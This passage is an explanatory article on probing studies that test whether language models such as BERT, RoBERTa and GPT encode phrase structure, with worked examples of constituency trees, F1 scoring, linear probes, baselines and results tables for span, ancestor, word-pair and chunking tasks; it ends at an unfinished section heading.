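# Testing whether language models encode phrase structure: classifiers for spans, word pairs, phrase boundaries and whole trees

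## Phrases, trees and classifiers trained on frozen representations

A constituent, or phrase, is a group of adjacent words that behaves as a unit in a sentence. Constituents can nest, as when a noun phrase sits inside a verb phrase, which sits inside a clause. A sentence's constituency tree is a diagram of this nesting. Language models learn from plain text without such diagrams, so researchers have to test how much phrase structure the models' internal vectors contain. The usual method is probing. Researchers freeze a trained model, record the vectors it computes for each word, and train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict grammatical labels from those vectors. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) traces it to two studies from 2015. In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022)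 used it to study phrases, and tried to recover phrase categories, phrase boundaries and complete trees from four models of the time.

### Constituents and their tree

The sentence "The old dog chased cats" has four constituents:

```
S
├── NP: The old dog
└── VP
    ├── chased
    └── NP: cats
```

The labels give the constituents' categories, with S for the clause, NP for a noun phrase and VP for a verb phrase. Another common label, PP, stands for a prepositional phrase such as "in the garden". The same tree can be written on one line as [S [NP The old dog] [VP chased [NP cats]]]. A single word can be a constituent, as "cats" is here, because a longer noun phrase could take its place ("chased three very slow cats").

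The textbook chapter *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a test for which groups of words form constituents, which goes back to the linguist Zellig Harris. If a simple form can replace a string of words, the string is probably a constituent. "It" can replace "The old dog", and "slept" can replace "chased cats", but no simple form can replace "dog chased". The words alone do not always determine the tree. In Groucho Marx's line "I shot an elephant in my pajamas", the last three words can belong to the noun phrase with "elephant" or to the verb phrase with "shot", and the joke depends on the listener picking the sensible tree first.

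To train or test anything on trees, researchers need a treebank, a corpus of sentences already annotated with their trees. Arps and colleagues used the Penn Treebank (PTB), a standard choice for English that dates from 1993. Treebank makers generally run a parser (a program that assigns trees) over each sentence and have linguists correct the output. The PTB's labels also include function tags, so the subject of a sentence is labeled NP-SBJ and a phrase of place may be labeled PP-LOC. Researchers often remove these tags to keep the number of categories small.

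The PTB follows one of several conventions for drawing trees, and its trees are rather flat. "The old dog" is an NP with three words directly under it. The small grammar that Jurafsky and Martin teach adds a layer, so that "morning flight" is a unit inside "a morning flight". By the same convention, "old dog" would be a unit inside "The old dog". A probe trained and scored on the PTB therefore measures agreement with the PTB's conventions. If a model's vectors grouped "old" with "dog", that grouping would not raise the score.

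### Scoring a predicted tree

The standard score for a predicted tree is labelled F1. A predicted constituent counts as correct only if the correct tree has one with the same first word, last word and category. Precision is the share of predicted constituents that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct tree's constituents that appear in the predicted tree. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

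Suppose a program outputs [S [NP The old dog] [NP chased cats]]. It has called "chased cats" a noun phrase, and has missed the one-word NP "cats". It proposes three constituents, and two of them are correct: the S and "The old dog". The correct tree has four. That gives:

- precision = 2/3 ≈ 0.67
- recall = 2/4 = 0.50
- labelled F1 = (2 × 2/3 × 1/2) / (2/3 + 1/2) = 4/7 ≈ 0.57

Papers usually report this as 57. Ignoring the category labels, all three predicted spans would match, and the score would rise to 86. One wrong label and one missing phrase lower the score a lot in a five-word sentence but would barely change it in a long one.

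### Phrases compared with dependencies

Many probing studies have looked for dependency trees rather than phrase-structure trees. As Jurafsky and Martin explain in *Dependency Parsing* (2026), a dependency tree has no phrase nodes, only labelled links from one word (the head) to another (the dependent). In the example sentence, "chased" is the root. "Dog" depends on it as subject and "cats" as object, while "The" and "old" depend on "dog" as determiner and adjectival modifier. Dependency trees are now the more common kind in language processing because they link a verb directly to its subject and object and work well for languages with free word order.

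A dependency tree still implies some groupings, because a word together with everything below it is usually a phrase. "Dog" with its dependents gives "The old dog", and "chased" with everything below it gives the whole sentence. But no word gives the verb phrase "chased cats", because the words below "chased" include its subject.

Arps and colleagues measured how much disappears in this way across the PTB by comparing the groups of words under each node in the two kinds of tree, ignoring labels. They found 97% of the dependency groupings in the constituency trees, but only 54% of the constituency groupings in the dependency trees. The 97% is not very surprising, since the most widely used English dependency treebanks were converted automatically from phrase-structure treebanks. But given the 54%, a study could recover every dependency link from a model's vectors and leave almost half of the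 phrases untested.

Constituency trees also leave out information. A bare constituency tree doesn't label subjects and objects, as a dependency tree does, although the PTB's function tags restore some of these labels. Another reason Arps and colleagues preferred constituents is that most linguistic theories use them.

### From words to vectors

The transformer is the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Transformers*). It first splits text into subword tokens, which are words or pieces of words, then looks up a learned vector for each token and adds information about its position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which takes in and outputs one vector per token. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes a new vector for each token from a weighted mix of information at other positions, and a small feed-forward network transforms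 the result.

These vectors are the representations that a probe takes as input. Before the first layer, the vector for "dog" depends only on the word and its position. After that, it also depends on the surrounding words, so "dog" has different vectors in "The old dog chased cats" and "Cats dog my steps". Older methods such as word2vec gave each word a single vector for all its uses. BERT, a Google model used in many probing studies, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each vector. With the input vector included, each token has 13 vectors, or 9,984 numbers, that a probe can use.

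BERT is a masked language model. Its training procedure, described in Jurafsky and Martin's *Masked Language Models* (2026), picks 15% of the tokens in a passage at random, replaces most of them with a placeholder, and trains the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. RoBERTa is a later masked model with a modified training procedure. The GPT and Llama families are left-to-right models, which are trained to predict the next token and attend only to the current token and earlier ones. Neither kind of training requires phrase annotations.

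The difference between bidirectional and left-to-right models matters for phrase structure. English allows the odd but grammatical sentence "The old dog the young", in which "The old" is the whole noun phrase and "dog" is a verb. Both trees are therefore still possible after the first three words of the example sentence, until "chased" rules one out. BERT's vector for "old" can reflect "chased", but a left-to-right model's vector for "old" cannot depend on later words, so a probe may fail on it because that context is missing.

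Arps and colleagues studied four models: BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT (a six-layer compressed BERT) and XLNet, which learns by predicting words in shuffled orders. All are small by later standards. BERT has about 100 million parameters, compared with 405 billion in Llama 3.

### Training a probe

Suppose the label to predict is the category of the smallest constituent containing each word. For "The old dog chased cats", the correct labels are NP, NP, NP, VP, NP.

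The experimenter first freezes the model's weights so that no information from the treebank can leak into them. In *Parsing as Pretraining*, Vilares, Strzyz and colleagues (2020) predicted whole PTB trees from BERT with a single-layer classifier. They got a labelled F1 of 78.2 with BERT frozen and 93.5 when training could adjust it as well. Adjusting BERT makes a better parser, but only the frozen score is useful for a probe, because it depends on vectors that BERT produced without any training on trees.

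Next, the experimenter runs the treebank's sentences through the frozen model and stores the vectors from one or more layers. Treebanks label words, but models work on subword tokens, so the experimenter needs a way to get one vector per word. If the model splits "chased" into two pieces, for example, Arps and colleagues average the two vectors, while other researchers keep only the first.

The probe itself is one formula. For a word with representation x, the probability of category j is

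P(j | x) = exp(W_j · x + b_j) / Σ_k exp(W_k · x + b_k)

or softmax(Wx + b) for short. W holds one row of weights for each category and b one constant for each. The probe multiplies every entry of x by a weight, adds up the results, and so arrives at one score per category; the exponentials and the division turn the scores into probabilities that sum to one. If the scores for "dog" came out as 2.0 for NP, 0.5 for VP and −1.0 for S, the probabilities would be about 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04, and the probe would answer NP.

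Training adjusts only W and b to raise the probability of the correct category across the training sentences. The classifier is then tested on sentences not used in training. Arps and colleagues made ten passes over the training data, with a penalty on large weights. For their whole-tree experiment, they trained on about 38,000 PTB sentences and tested on another 5,500.

A linear probe is among the simplest classifiers. With 28 categories and the vectors of one BERT layer, it has 21,532 adjustable numbers. Arps and colleagues' probes are larger when they take in several layers or two words at once, but they are still linear, meaning that they compute weighted sums with no intermediate steps. When such a probe succeeds, researchers call the categories linearly separable in the representations.

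### Why the probe is weak

A stronger classifier would usually score higher, but it can do so by learning syntax itself. Vilares and colleagues showed this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random vector, with no language model involved, and predicting PTB trees from these vectors. A single-layer classifier reached a labelled F1 of 32.9. A two-layer BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the whole sentence in both directions, reached 80.7 with the same kind of random vectors, which is higher than the 78.2 the single-layer classifier reached on frozen BERT. The BiLSTM had learned a good deal of English syntax from the treebank, so its score is almost no evidence of what the vectors encode.

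*On the data requirements of probing* (2022) lists this among the standard worries about large probes, and describes the purpose of probing as measuring how easily a property can be decoded from a representation. Belinkov reports a counterargument to the restriction by Pimentel and colleagues, who say that anyone who wants the best estimate of how much information the vectors hold should use the most powerful probe available. I think one camp is measuring how easily information can be read from the vectors, and the other how much information they contain.

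Linear probes are still widely used. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) defines them by the same weighted sum. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) studies 25 models with an even simpler probe, a single direction computed as the difference between the average vectors of two classes of sentence.

### The random-weights baseline

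Even a weak probe can score fairly well, for example because one label is very common. In the example sentence, a classifier that labeled every word NP would be right on four words out of five. A probing score therefore needs a baseline for comparison.

One widely used comparison is the random-weights baseline. The experimenter replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers and trains the same probe on the resulting vectors. Arps and colleagues kept BERT's vocabulary and learned input vectors but randomised all the transformer weights above them. The resulting vectors still encode each word's identity, its rough position and some scrambled information about its neighbours. A probe can infer a lot about phrase structure from this. For example, "the" nearly always opens a noun phrase. In the whole-tree experiment, the baseline reached a labelled F1 of 51.4, against 80.4 for the trained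 BERT and 82.6 for RoBERTa.

The baseline shows that word identity, position and the bare architecture, together with whatever the probe learned from the treebank, could not have produced the full score. The 29-point gap between random and trained BERT must come from what training put into the layers. The RoBERTa comparison is slightly less exact because the baseline has BERT's vocabulary and input vectors. The gain from training could reflect phrase structure or something that tends to accompany it, such as word meaning, and the baseline does not distinguish between them. It also does not directly measure how much a probe can memorise, which researchers test using control tasks with arbitrary labels.

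### From prediction to encoding to use

A probing experiment measures how accurately a classifier trained on a model's frozen representations predicts labels on new sentences. People want to conclude from this accuracy that the model encodes phrase structure, meaning that its representations carry the information that "chased cats" is a verb phrase, in a form that the probe did not create. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on the strength of the probe, the baselines and the test sentences.

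Whether the model uses phrase structure is a separate question. If it does, the information about "chased cats" affects which words it predicts. Belinkov points out that the probe and the model are trained separately, and that the probe's score isn't tied to the task the model was trained on, so a probe can score highly even if the model ignores the property. Testing whether the model uses the property requires an intervention, in which researchers alter the representations and check whether the predictions change.

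Arps and colleagues state that they make no claim about whether the model's predictions rely on the categories they probe for. They were mainly interested in linguistic theory, specifically in which grammatical categories emerge when a model learns from unlabelled text alone. For that purpose, it would be enough to show that the model encodes the categories.

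## Predicting the category of a span or of a pair of words

The easiest way to test for phrase categories is span labelling, in which the experimenter gives the probe the start and end of a constituent and the probe only has to predict its label. For "The old dog chased cats", the probe would receive the vectors for "chased cats" and should output VP. In ancestor prediction, the probe receives only one word, without any constituent boundaries, and predicts the categories of the constituents above it. In lowest common ancestor (LCA) prediction, which Arps and colleagues used, the probe receives two words and predicts the category of the smallest constituent that contains both.

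### Labelling a span with known boundaries

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) put eight annotation tasks into one format, which they called edge probing, in *What Do You Learn from Context?* Each annotation becomes a label on one span, such as a constituent's category, or on a pair of spans. Semantic roles require a pair because they describe a phrase's part in the event that a verb describes. For "chased" and "The old dog", the correct label marks the dog as the one doing the chasing.

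The probe first shrinks each frozen vector to 256 numbers with a learned linear map. It then merges the vectors inside the span into a single vector by attention pooling. Each word i gets a score z_i, which is a weighted sum of the entries of its shrunken vector e_i. The scores become weights a_i, and the span's vector r is the weighted sum:

a_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

r = Σ_i a_i e_i

Both sums include only the words in the span. If "chased" scored 2 and "cats" scored 0, their weights would be about 0.88 and 0.12, so the vector for the verb phrase would come mostly from the vector for its verb. A two-layer classifier then turns r into a separate yes-or-no probability for each category. When a task has two spans, the probe pools each with its own weights and joins the results end to end before classifying them.

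The probe pools only the vectors inside the span, so it can use information about the rest of the sentence only if those vectors already encode it. Unlike the linear probes of Arps and colleagues, the classifier has a hidden layer and can learn nonlinear boundaries, so a high score doesn't show that the categories are linearly separable.

Tenney and colleagues trained the probe on 1.9 million constituents from about 116,000 sentences of OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus, using 30 categories. They tested five models:

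- CoVe, the encoder of an English-German translation system
- ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks that read in both directions
- the first GPT
- BERT-base and BERT-large

As a baseline, they trained the same probe on word vectors that contain no information about context. The F1 scores for constituents were:

| Model | Word vectors only | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| CoVe | 56.1 | 81.6 |
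| ELMo | 69.1 | 84.6 |
| GPT | 65.1 | 84.6 |
| BERT-base | 68.4 | 86.7 |
| BERT-large | 69.0 | 87.0 |

The full scores for GPT and BERT come from a learned weighted average of all layers. BERT-large reached 80.1 with only the top layer and the word vectors.

A baseline of 69 is high for a probe with no context, but the words inside a phrase often indicate its category. A span that contains "the" and a noun but no verb is very likely a noun phrase. The baseline ignores word order, because a weighted sum is the same whatever order the words are in. The word-only probe therefore computes the same vector for "saw the dog", which is a verb phrase, and "the dog saw", which is a clause in "what the dog saw", so it must get at least one of them wrong. The 18 points that BERT-large gains over its baseline come from context, including the order of the words inside the span.

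Very little of that context has to come from distant words. Tenney and colleagues added a layer to ELMo's word-only baseline that combines each word's vector with those of the two words on either side. This baseline matched the full ELMo on constituents. They concluded that ELMo encodes a lot of information about constituents, but most of it is local.

The "local" baseline's probe still pools over the whole span, so for a 15-word clause it has access to all 15 words and two more at each end. The result therefore shows that a constituent's category is predictable from its own words and their immediate neighbours, which is not very surprising. The extra layer also learned from 1.9 million labelled constituents, so it could pick up syntax from the annotations, much as the BiLSTM on random vectors did in the experiments of Vilares and colleagues. ELMo's layers were trained without such labels.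 The match between the baseline and ELMo shows that the task doesn't need long-range information, but it doesn't show how much of that information ELMo has.

Tenney and colleagues also replaced ELMo's trained weights above the word vectors with random ones. The random network did better than the word-only baseline, but the trained weights accounted for more than 70% of ELMo's improvement over that baseline, on average across all the tasks.

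The main limit of span labelling is that the experimenter supplies the boundaries. Every span in the training and test data is a real constituent, so the probe never has to reject a span like "dog chased" or find the phrases itself. Its F1 measures only whether the labels are right, so a score of 87 is not comparable with a labelled F1 of 87 for whole trees, where a wrong boundary lowers the score as much as a wrong label. In principle, a model could score perfectly on this task with vectors that contain no information about where phrases begin. Short, frequent spans can also appear in both the training and test data, which lets a probe label them correctly by memorising them.

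### Span labelling on newer models

Results on larger models are harder to interpret. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?*, ran edge probing on BERT-base, T5-base and Llama-3-8B, mainly to test whether adding a dependency tree to the vectors would help. With nothing added, the constituent scores were 54.4 for BERT-base, 50.3 for T5-base and 55.6 for Llama.

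These scores are about 30 points below those of Tenney and colleagues, mostly or entirely because the test is different. Zhou and colleagues used 78 labels instead of 30, and they averaged F1 over labels so that a very rare category counts as much as NP. Their probe also receives only the first token of each span. "The old dog" and "The old dog chased cats" start with the same token. The probe therefore gets the same vector for the noun phrase and the clause and can't label both correctly, which limits the score any model can reach.

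Using the first token would especially disadvantage an ordinary left-to-right model, because its vector for "The" cannot depend on anything after it. This study used a version of Llama further trained to attend in both directions. It has roughly 70 times as many parameters as BERT-base and scored about one point higher. That is weak evidence that size makes little difference, since a probe whose maximum score is so low could easily miss a real improvement. When Zhou and colleagues put two more trainable layers in front of the classifier, BERT rose to 61.2 and Llama to 61.1.

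*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) tests 13 left-to-right models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen families for contrasts that a theory of phrase structure predicts between kinds of embedded clause. The contrast for finite clauses (those with a tensed verb) appeared in all 13 models, and in the median model it was statistically significant in 94% of layers. Newer left-to-right models therefore encode some phrase structure, but this result can't be compared with BERT-large's 87.0 because the test doesn't involve predicting category labels.

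### Categories above a single word

In ancestor prediction, the probe receives the vector of one word and predicts the category of its parent, grandparent or great-grandparent, which are the first, second and third constituents above it in the tree. For "cats" in the example sentence, these labels are NP, VP and S. For "dog", the parent is NP and the grandparent is S, and there is no great-grandparent.

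Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, used this task on recurrent networks with four kinds of training: language modelling, translation, dependency parsing and semantic role labelling. Their classifier had one hidden layer. As a baseline, they gave each word the label it most often has, regardless of context. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, repeated the task on the Penn Treebank with a linear probe and newer models. Words without a great-grandparent got the label "None", which the probe also had to predict. Their baseline was GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. The accuracies, in percent, were:

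| Study and input | Parent | Grandparent | Great-grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blevins and colleagues: most frequent label | 81.9 | 54.2 | 45.1 |
| Blevins and colleagues: language model, best layer | 92.3 | 78.6 | 64.2 |
| Liu and colleagues: GloVe | 81.8 | 54.0 | 41.2 |
| Liu and colleagues: GPT, all layers | 92.1 | 73.1 | 64.6 |
| Liu and colleagues: BERT-base, all layers | 95.8 | 81.7 | 67.5 |
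| Liu and colleagues: BERT-large, all layers | 96.3 | 83.5 | 68.9 |

The highest scores, which are for predicting a word's parent category, are the least informative because that category depends mostly on the word itself. A probe can predict it with 82% accuracy without any context. BERT-large improves on GloVe by 14.5 points for parents, 29.5 for grandparents and 27.7 for great-grandparents. Accuracy thus falls sharply at higher levels of the tree, while the gain from context roughly doubles. Blevins and colleagues also found that deeper layers were generally best for predicting labels higher in the tree.

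GPT does worse than BERT-base at all three levels, and the gap is largest for grandparents, at 8.6 points. This is probably partly because GPT processes text only from left to right. In the span-labelling results of Tenney and colleagues, GPT was only about two points behind BERT-base, but there the probe pools over all the words of the phrase, and the last word's vector can draw on everything before it. The two models also differ in training data, which may explain some of the gap.

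The low scores for great-grandparents could mean that the vectors lack the information, or that a linear probe is too weak to extract it. Liu and colleagues tried stronger probes on ELMo. The linear probe reached 67.5%, and adding a hidden layer raised this to 78.8%. Instead adding a recurrent network that reads the sentence's vectors in order, with almost the same number of parameters as the hidden layer, raised it to 85.0%. Because the recurrent network helped more, Liu and colleagues concluded that ELMo's vectors lack information that the task needs and that a small network can learn from the labels. But the recurrent network also reads the earlier words' vectors, so some of its gain may come from information that ELMo encodes there. Either way, a linear probe on a word's own vector misses much of the information about the word's great-grandparent.

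In *Encodings of Source Syntax* (2020), a study of translation systems, simple classifiers trained on a translation encoder's vectors predicted ancestor labels more accurately than recurrent networks trained directly on those labels. This held for parent, grandparent and great-grandparent labels, and the difference was largest for great-grandparents. The recurrent networks learned only from the limited labelled data, while the classifiers could also use what the encoder had learned from translation. That evidently included information useful for predicting phrase labels that the labelled sentences alone did not provide.

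### The smallest constituent that contains two words

For LCA prediction, Arps and colleagues take two words from a sentence and train a linear probe to predict the category of the smallest constituent containing both. The PTB gives 28 possible categories once they remove the function tags. For "The old dog chased cats", the labels are:

| | The | old | dog | chased | cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
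| **The** | NP | NP | NP | S | S |
| **old** | | NP | NP | S | S |
| **dog** | | | NP | S | S |
| **chased** | | | | VP | VP |
| **cats** | | | | | NP |

The row gives the left word and the column gives the right word. The smallest constituent containing both "the" and "dog" is the noun phrase "The old dog", so their label is NP. For "chased" and "cats", it is the verb phrase, so their label is VP. "Dog" and "chased" are neighbours, but the smallest constituent containing both is the whole clause, so their label is S.

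The task also pairs each word with itself. The label for such a pair is the category of the smallest phrase containing the word, so predicting the diagonal of the table is the same as parent prediction.

Labelling word pairs gives the probe less information than span labelling does, because the input doesn't mark "The old dog" as a phrase. To label "old" and "dog" differently from "old" and "chased", the probe needs some information about which words belong together. However, the label identifies only a category. In a sentence with one clause inside another, two pairs can both have the label S because of different clauses, and the probe can label both correctly without distinguishing the clauses. Rebuilding a tree from such labels also requires information about depth.

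A sentence of n words has n(n + 1)/2 pairs, so a 20-word sentence has 210. In most pairs, the words are far apart and their lowest common ancestor is near the top of the tree. In the PTB training data, 39.2% of all pairs have the label S, 25.4% VP and 22.7% NP. Adjective phrases (ADJP) account for 0.68%. A probe trained on pairs in these proportions could score well without learning to predict most categories.

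The April 2022 preprint by Arps and colleagues describes a remedy. They trained on 100,000 pairs and set each category's share of the sample halfway between its natural share and an equal share for every category:

f_s(y) = (f(y) + 1/|Y|) / 2

Here f(y) is the natural share of category y and |Y| is the number of categories. With 28 categories, an equal share is 1/28, or 3.57%. The formula gives (39.20 + 3.57)/2 = 21.4% for S and (0.68 + 3.57)/2 = 2.1% for adjective phrases. The sample would contain about 21,400 S pairs instead of 39,200, and about 2,100 adjective-phrase pairs instead of 680. This reduces the ratio of S pairs to adjective-phrase pairs from nearly sixty to about ten.

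The version that Arps and colleagues published in December 2022 leaves out this description and reports somewhat different scores, such as 82.8% for RoBERTa instead of the preprint's 84.4%. They may have changed the sample. The scores below are from the published version.

### Results for one word and for two

The probe takes the vectors from all layers, which for RoBERTa means 9,984 numbers per word. Placing the vectors of the two words end to end (concatenation) gives 19,968 inputs, and with 28 categories the probe has 559,132 adjustable numbers. That is a lot of capacity for a simple classifier, so the comparisons matter more than the raw score. Arps and colleagues also trained probes on one word of the pair, and on two other combinations of the vectors. The accuracies, in percent, were:

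| Input to the probe | RoBERTa | BERT | DistilBERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words, concatenated | 82.8 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 83.1 |
| Both words, signed maximum | 69.3 | 63.4 | 68.6 | 70.5 |
| Both words, averaged | 63.9 | 62.3 | 66.8 | 57.5 |
| Left word only | 66.5 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 62.1 |
| Right word only | 40.8 | 40.9 | 43.6 | 40.7 |

RoBERTa scores 82.8%, compared with 59.4% for the random-weights baseline. The 23.4-point difference comes from what its layers learned in training.

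The four models score within about two points of each other on concatenated vectors. DistilBERT has half as many layers as BERT but scores almost the same.

With only the right word of a pair, RoBERTa's probe is correct for 40.8% of pairs, barely above the roughly 39% it would get by always answering S. With only the left word, it reaches 66.5%. Arps and colleagues expected the left word to be more informative because English trees in the PTB are mostly right-branching, meaning that new phrases tend to open on the right-hand side of the phrase above them. In such a tree, the left word of a pair is usually closer to the constituent that contains both.

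A longer sentence makes this clearer:

[S [NP Dogs] [VP think [SBAR that [S [NP cats] [VP chased [NP mice]]]]]]

Each left word in the sentence has the same label with every word after it. For "think" the label is always VP, and for "that" it is always SBAR, the PTB's label for a clause introduced by a word like "that". Knowing only the right word is not enough to determine the label, since "mice" has the label S with "Dogs" and "cats", VP with "think" and "chased", and SBAR with "that".

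The left word does not always determine the label. In "The old dog chased cats", "The" has the label NP with "dog" but S with "chased", because the subject phrase "The old dog" ends before "chased". To label such pairs correctly, the probe needs information about whether the right word is inside the phrase. The second vector helps with this, and adding it raises RoBERTa's score by 16 points over the left word alone.

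### Ways of combining two vectors

Averaging takes the mean of the two vectors, entry by entry. It was common in earlier probing work on pairs of words. The signed maximum keeps, for each entry, whichever of the two values is further from zero, with its sign. Suppose that the left word's vector is (4, 1) and the right word's is (−3, 3):

- concatenation: (4, 1, −3, 3)
- average: (0.5, 2)
- signed maximum: (4, 3)

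The first entry of both vectors was large, but the signs were opposite, so averaging almost wiped it out. Arps and colleagues say this cancellation is why averaging loses the most information. The signed maximum keeps the strong values but discards the weaker ones and doesn't record which word each value came from, whereas concatenation keeps all of this information.

Averaging also discards the order of the words. If the two vectors in the example changed places, the average would still be (0.5, 2). For a linear probe, the effect is easy to write down. On concatenated vectors, the score for a category is

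W_left · x_left + W_right · x_right + b

with separate weights for each word. On averaged vectors it is

W · (x_left + x_right)/2 + b

which is the same formula with the two sets of weights forced to be equal. Right-branching trees make that restriction costly, since the left word is a good predictor and the right word a poor one. A probe on concatenated vectors can give the left word more influence. A probe on averages has to treat both alike.

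In all four models, averaging the two words' vectors gives lower accuracy than discarding the right-hand word's vector altogether, by 4.6 points for XLNet. An experimenter who tried only averaging might have concluded that these models encode LCA categories poorly, when the low accuracy came from how the vectors were combined.

Concatenation doubles the number of weights, so its higher accuracy could come from a greater capacity to memorise. However, Arps and colleagues found no matching rise in its accuracy on a control task with arbitrary labels. The rows of the table may also come from slightly different experiments, because the concatenation scores changed by up to two points between the preprint and the published version, while the scores for averages, signed maxima and single words stayed the same. A discrepancy of this size would not change the ranking, since concatenation leads the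 next-best input by at least 12 points in every model.

Even with concatenated vectors, a linear probe only adds up what each word contributes separately, so it cannot directly check whether two entries match. Liu and colleagues used linear probes for relations between words and added a third block of inputs, the products of the two vectors' corresponding entries. These products let the probe respond to combinations, such as both entries being large. The probe of Arps and colleagues reaches its 82.8% without them.

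### Which categories the probe confuses

Arps and colleagues published a table of RoBERTa's correct and incorrect predictions for seven of the 28 categories, covering about 428,000 test pairs. S makes up 40% of these pairs, so the test data seem to keep the categories' natural proportions even if the training sample did not.

Counting only confusions among the seven categories, the probe correctly labels 93% of S pairs, 85% of NP pairs and 83% of VP pairs. It does worst on adjective phrases, at 60%, labeling about a fifth of them as noun phrases and about an eighth as verb phrases. Around 70% of the errors in the table are confusions among S, NP and VP, partly because these categories are so common. The most frequent error is labeling a VP pair as S, which happens 8,389 times.

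The classifier confuses noun phrases with every other category. Arps and colleagues suggest that this is because the label NP covers too many different constructions, including noun phrases with relative clauses and appositions (as in "Rex, an old dog"). Two words inside a relative clause may be in a constituent that looks much like any other clause, while a pair made up of the noun and a word from the clause has the label NP.

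Rare categories show the opposite problem, in that the probe predicts them too often. It finds 91% of the adverb-phrase (ADVP) pairs, but only 54% of the pairs it labels ADVP are correct. For SBAR the figures are 87% and 63%. This would be expected if the training sample over-represents rare categories. By the preprint's formula, ADVP pairs would be about five times as common in training as in ordinary text. The rebalancing helps the probe learn rare categories but somewhat lowers its overall accuracy.

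### Why distant pairs are easier

All four models do better on words that are further apart, although long-distance relations are usually harder. When Tenney and colleagues had classifiers predict the grammatical relation between a word and its head, ELMo's score fell by seven points as the number of words between them rose from zero to eight, and the scores of baselines with only local context fell much faster.

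In LCA prediction, a classifier can often guess the label from the distance between the two words. Words at opposite ends of a sentence usually have their lowest common ancestor near the top of the tree, where the label is usually S. A simple rule could ignore the words themselves and predict S if they are at least two positions apart and NP otherwise. In "The old dog chased cats", this rule gets four of the five self-pairs right, two of the four neighbouring pairs and five of the six others, for a total of 11 out of 15, or 73%.

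A linear probe on concatenated vectors can use this shortcut if the vectors encode position linearly. It can subtract the left word's position from the right word's to get the distance between them. A probe on averaged vectors gives both words the same weights, so it can only add their positions. Some of the advantage of concatenation may therefore come from distance rather than phrase structure. Arps and colleagues found that, in the 12-layer models, the probe used position information from the input vectors to identify distant pairs with the label S.

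The random-weights baseline limits how much distance can explain. It also uses concatenated vectors and keeps BERT's input vectors, so the same shortcut was available, but it reached only 59.4%. Distance is unlikely to account for most of the trained model's 23-point lead unless training also makes position easier to read. A stricter test would compare the trained and random models on pairs at the same distance. Arps and colleagues plot accuracy against distance only for the trained models, so it isn't clear how large the gap is among close pairs, where S is less common and the probe has to tell one kind of phrase from another.

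## Predicting where phrases begin and end

Chunking tests for phrase boundaries more directly than span labelling or LCA prediction. The probe receives the vector of a single word and predicts the word's place in a short phrase, such as the phrase's beginning or end. In span labelling, the experimenter supplies the boundaries, and in LCA prediction, the probe can label many pairs correctly without locating the boundaries.

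### Where chunking comes from

In the early 1990s, the linguist Steven Abney began *Parsing By Chunks* with an intuition about how he read: "[when I read] [a sentence], [I read it] [a chunk] [at a time]". A typical chunk has one content word, such as a noun or a verb, with function words like "the" or "at" around it in a fixed pattern. Pauses in speech tend to fall between chunks.

Abney used this to split parsing into two steps. A "chunker" groups the words into chunks, and an "attacher" then joins the chunks into a tree. The first step needs only a simple grammar, because the order of words inside a chunk is rigid. The second is harder, because how chunks combine depends on the particular words in them. In "I shot an elephant in my pajamas", the chunker finds "an elephant" and "in my pajamas" on either reading, and the attacher then decides whether "in my pajamas" attaches to "shot" or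 to "an elephant".

Chunking became a standard task with a competition in 2000. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2000 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and Buchholz, 2000) defines it as dividing text into non-overlapping groups of syntactically related words. The groups are also flat, meaning that no chunk contains another. Each word gets a tag: B for the first word of a chunk, I for any later word in it, and O for a word outside all chunks. The B and I tags also include the chunk's category. "The old dog chased cats" becomes B-NP, I-NP, I-NP, B-VP, B-NP. Hugging Face, which hosts a copy of the data, lists 8,937 training sentences and 2,013 test sentences.

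The usual score is F1 over whole chunks, which is stricter than tag accuracy. Suppose a program wrongly tags "old" as B-NP. Four of its five tags are right, for an accuracy of 80%. But it has proposed four chunks ("The", "old dog", "chased" and "cats"), and only two of them are among the three correct ones, so its F1 is 57. According to CLiPS, the Antwerp research centre that hosts the competition's web page, six of the 11 competing systems scored between 91.5 and 92.5, and two did much better.

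### Linear probes on the CoNLL-2000 chunks

Liu and colleagues trained linear probes on the same data. They also tried a related task, conjunct identification, in which the probe has to find the phrases that a word like "and" joins. In "The old dog chased cats and ate three very slow mice", these are "chased cats" and "ate three very slow mice". The scores for each model's best layer were:

| Input | Chunking | Conjunct identification |
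|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 62.3 | 10.5 |
| GPT | 86.1 | 33.1 |
| ELMo | 90.0 | 38.7 |
| BERT-base | 92.6 | 43.9 |
| BERT-large | 93.6 | 47.8 |

A linear probe given one word's BERT-base vector at a time does about as well as most of the systems that researchers built for this task in 2000. The probe scores 30 points lower with GloVe vectors, which don't change with context.

GPT scores 6.5 points below BERT-base, even though the B and I tags suit a left-to-right model fairly well. Whether "old" begins a chunk depends mostly on the words before it, and the end of a chunk shows up only in the tag of the next word. A tagset that marks ends directly should be harder for such a model, because the end of a phrase can depend on words the model hasn't seen yet. For example, "old" is the last word of its phrase in "The old dog the young" but not in "The old dog chased cats".

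The scores for conjuncts are much lower, so high chunking scores are weak evidence about the boundaries of longer phrases. Conjuncts can be long and can contain other phrases, so finding their edges takes more than recognising a local pattern of determiner, adjective and noun. Stronger probes on ELMo's vectors did much better, as they did with great-grandparent labels. Adding a hidden layer raised the score from 38.7 to 55.1, and a much larger probe with a two-layer BiLSTM reached 87.1.

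### Tagging the shortest phrase

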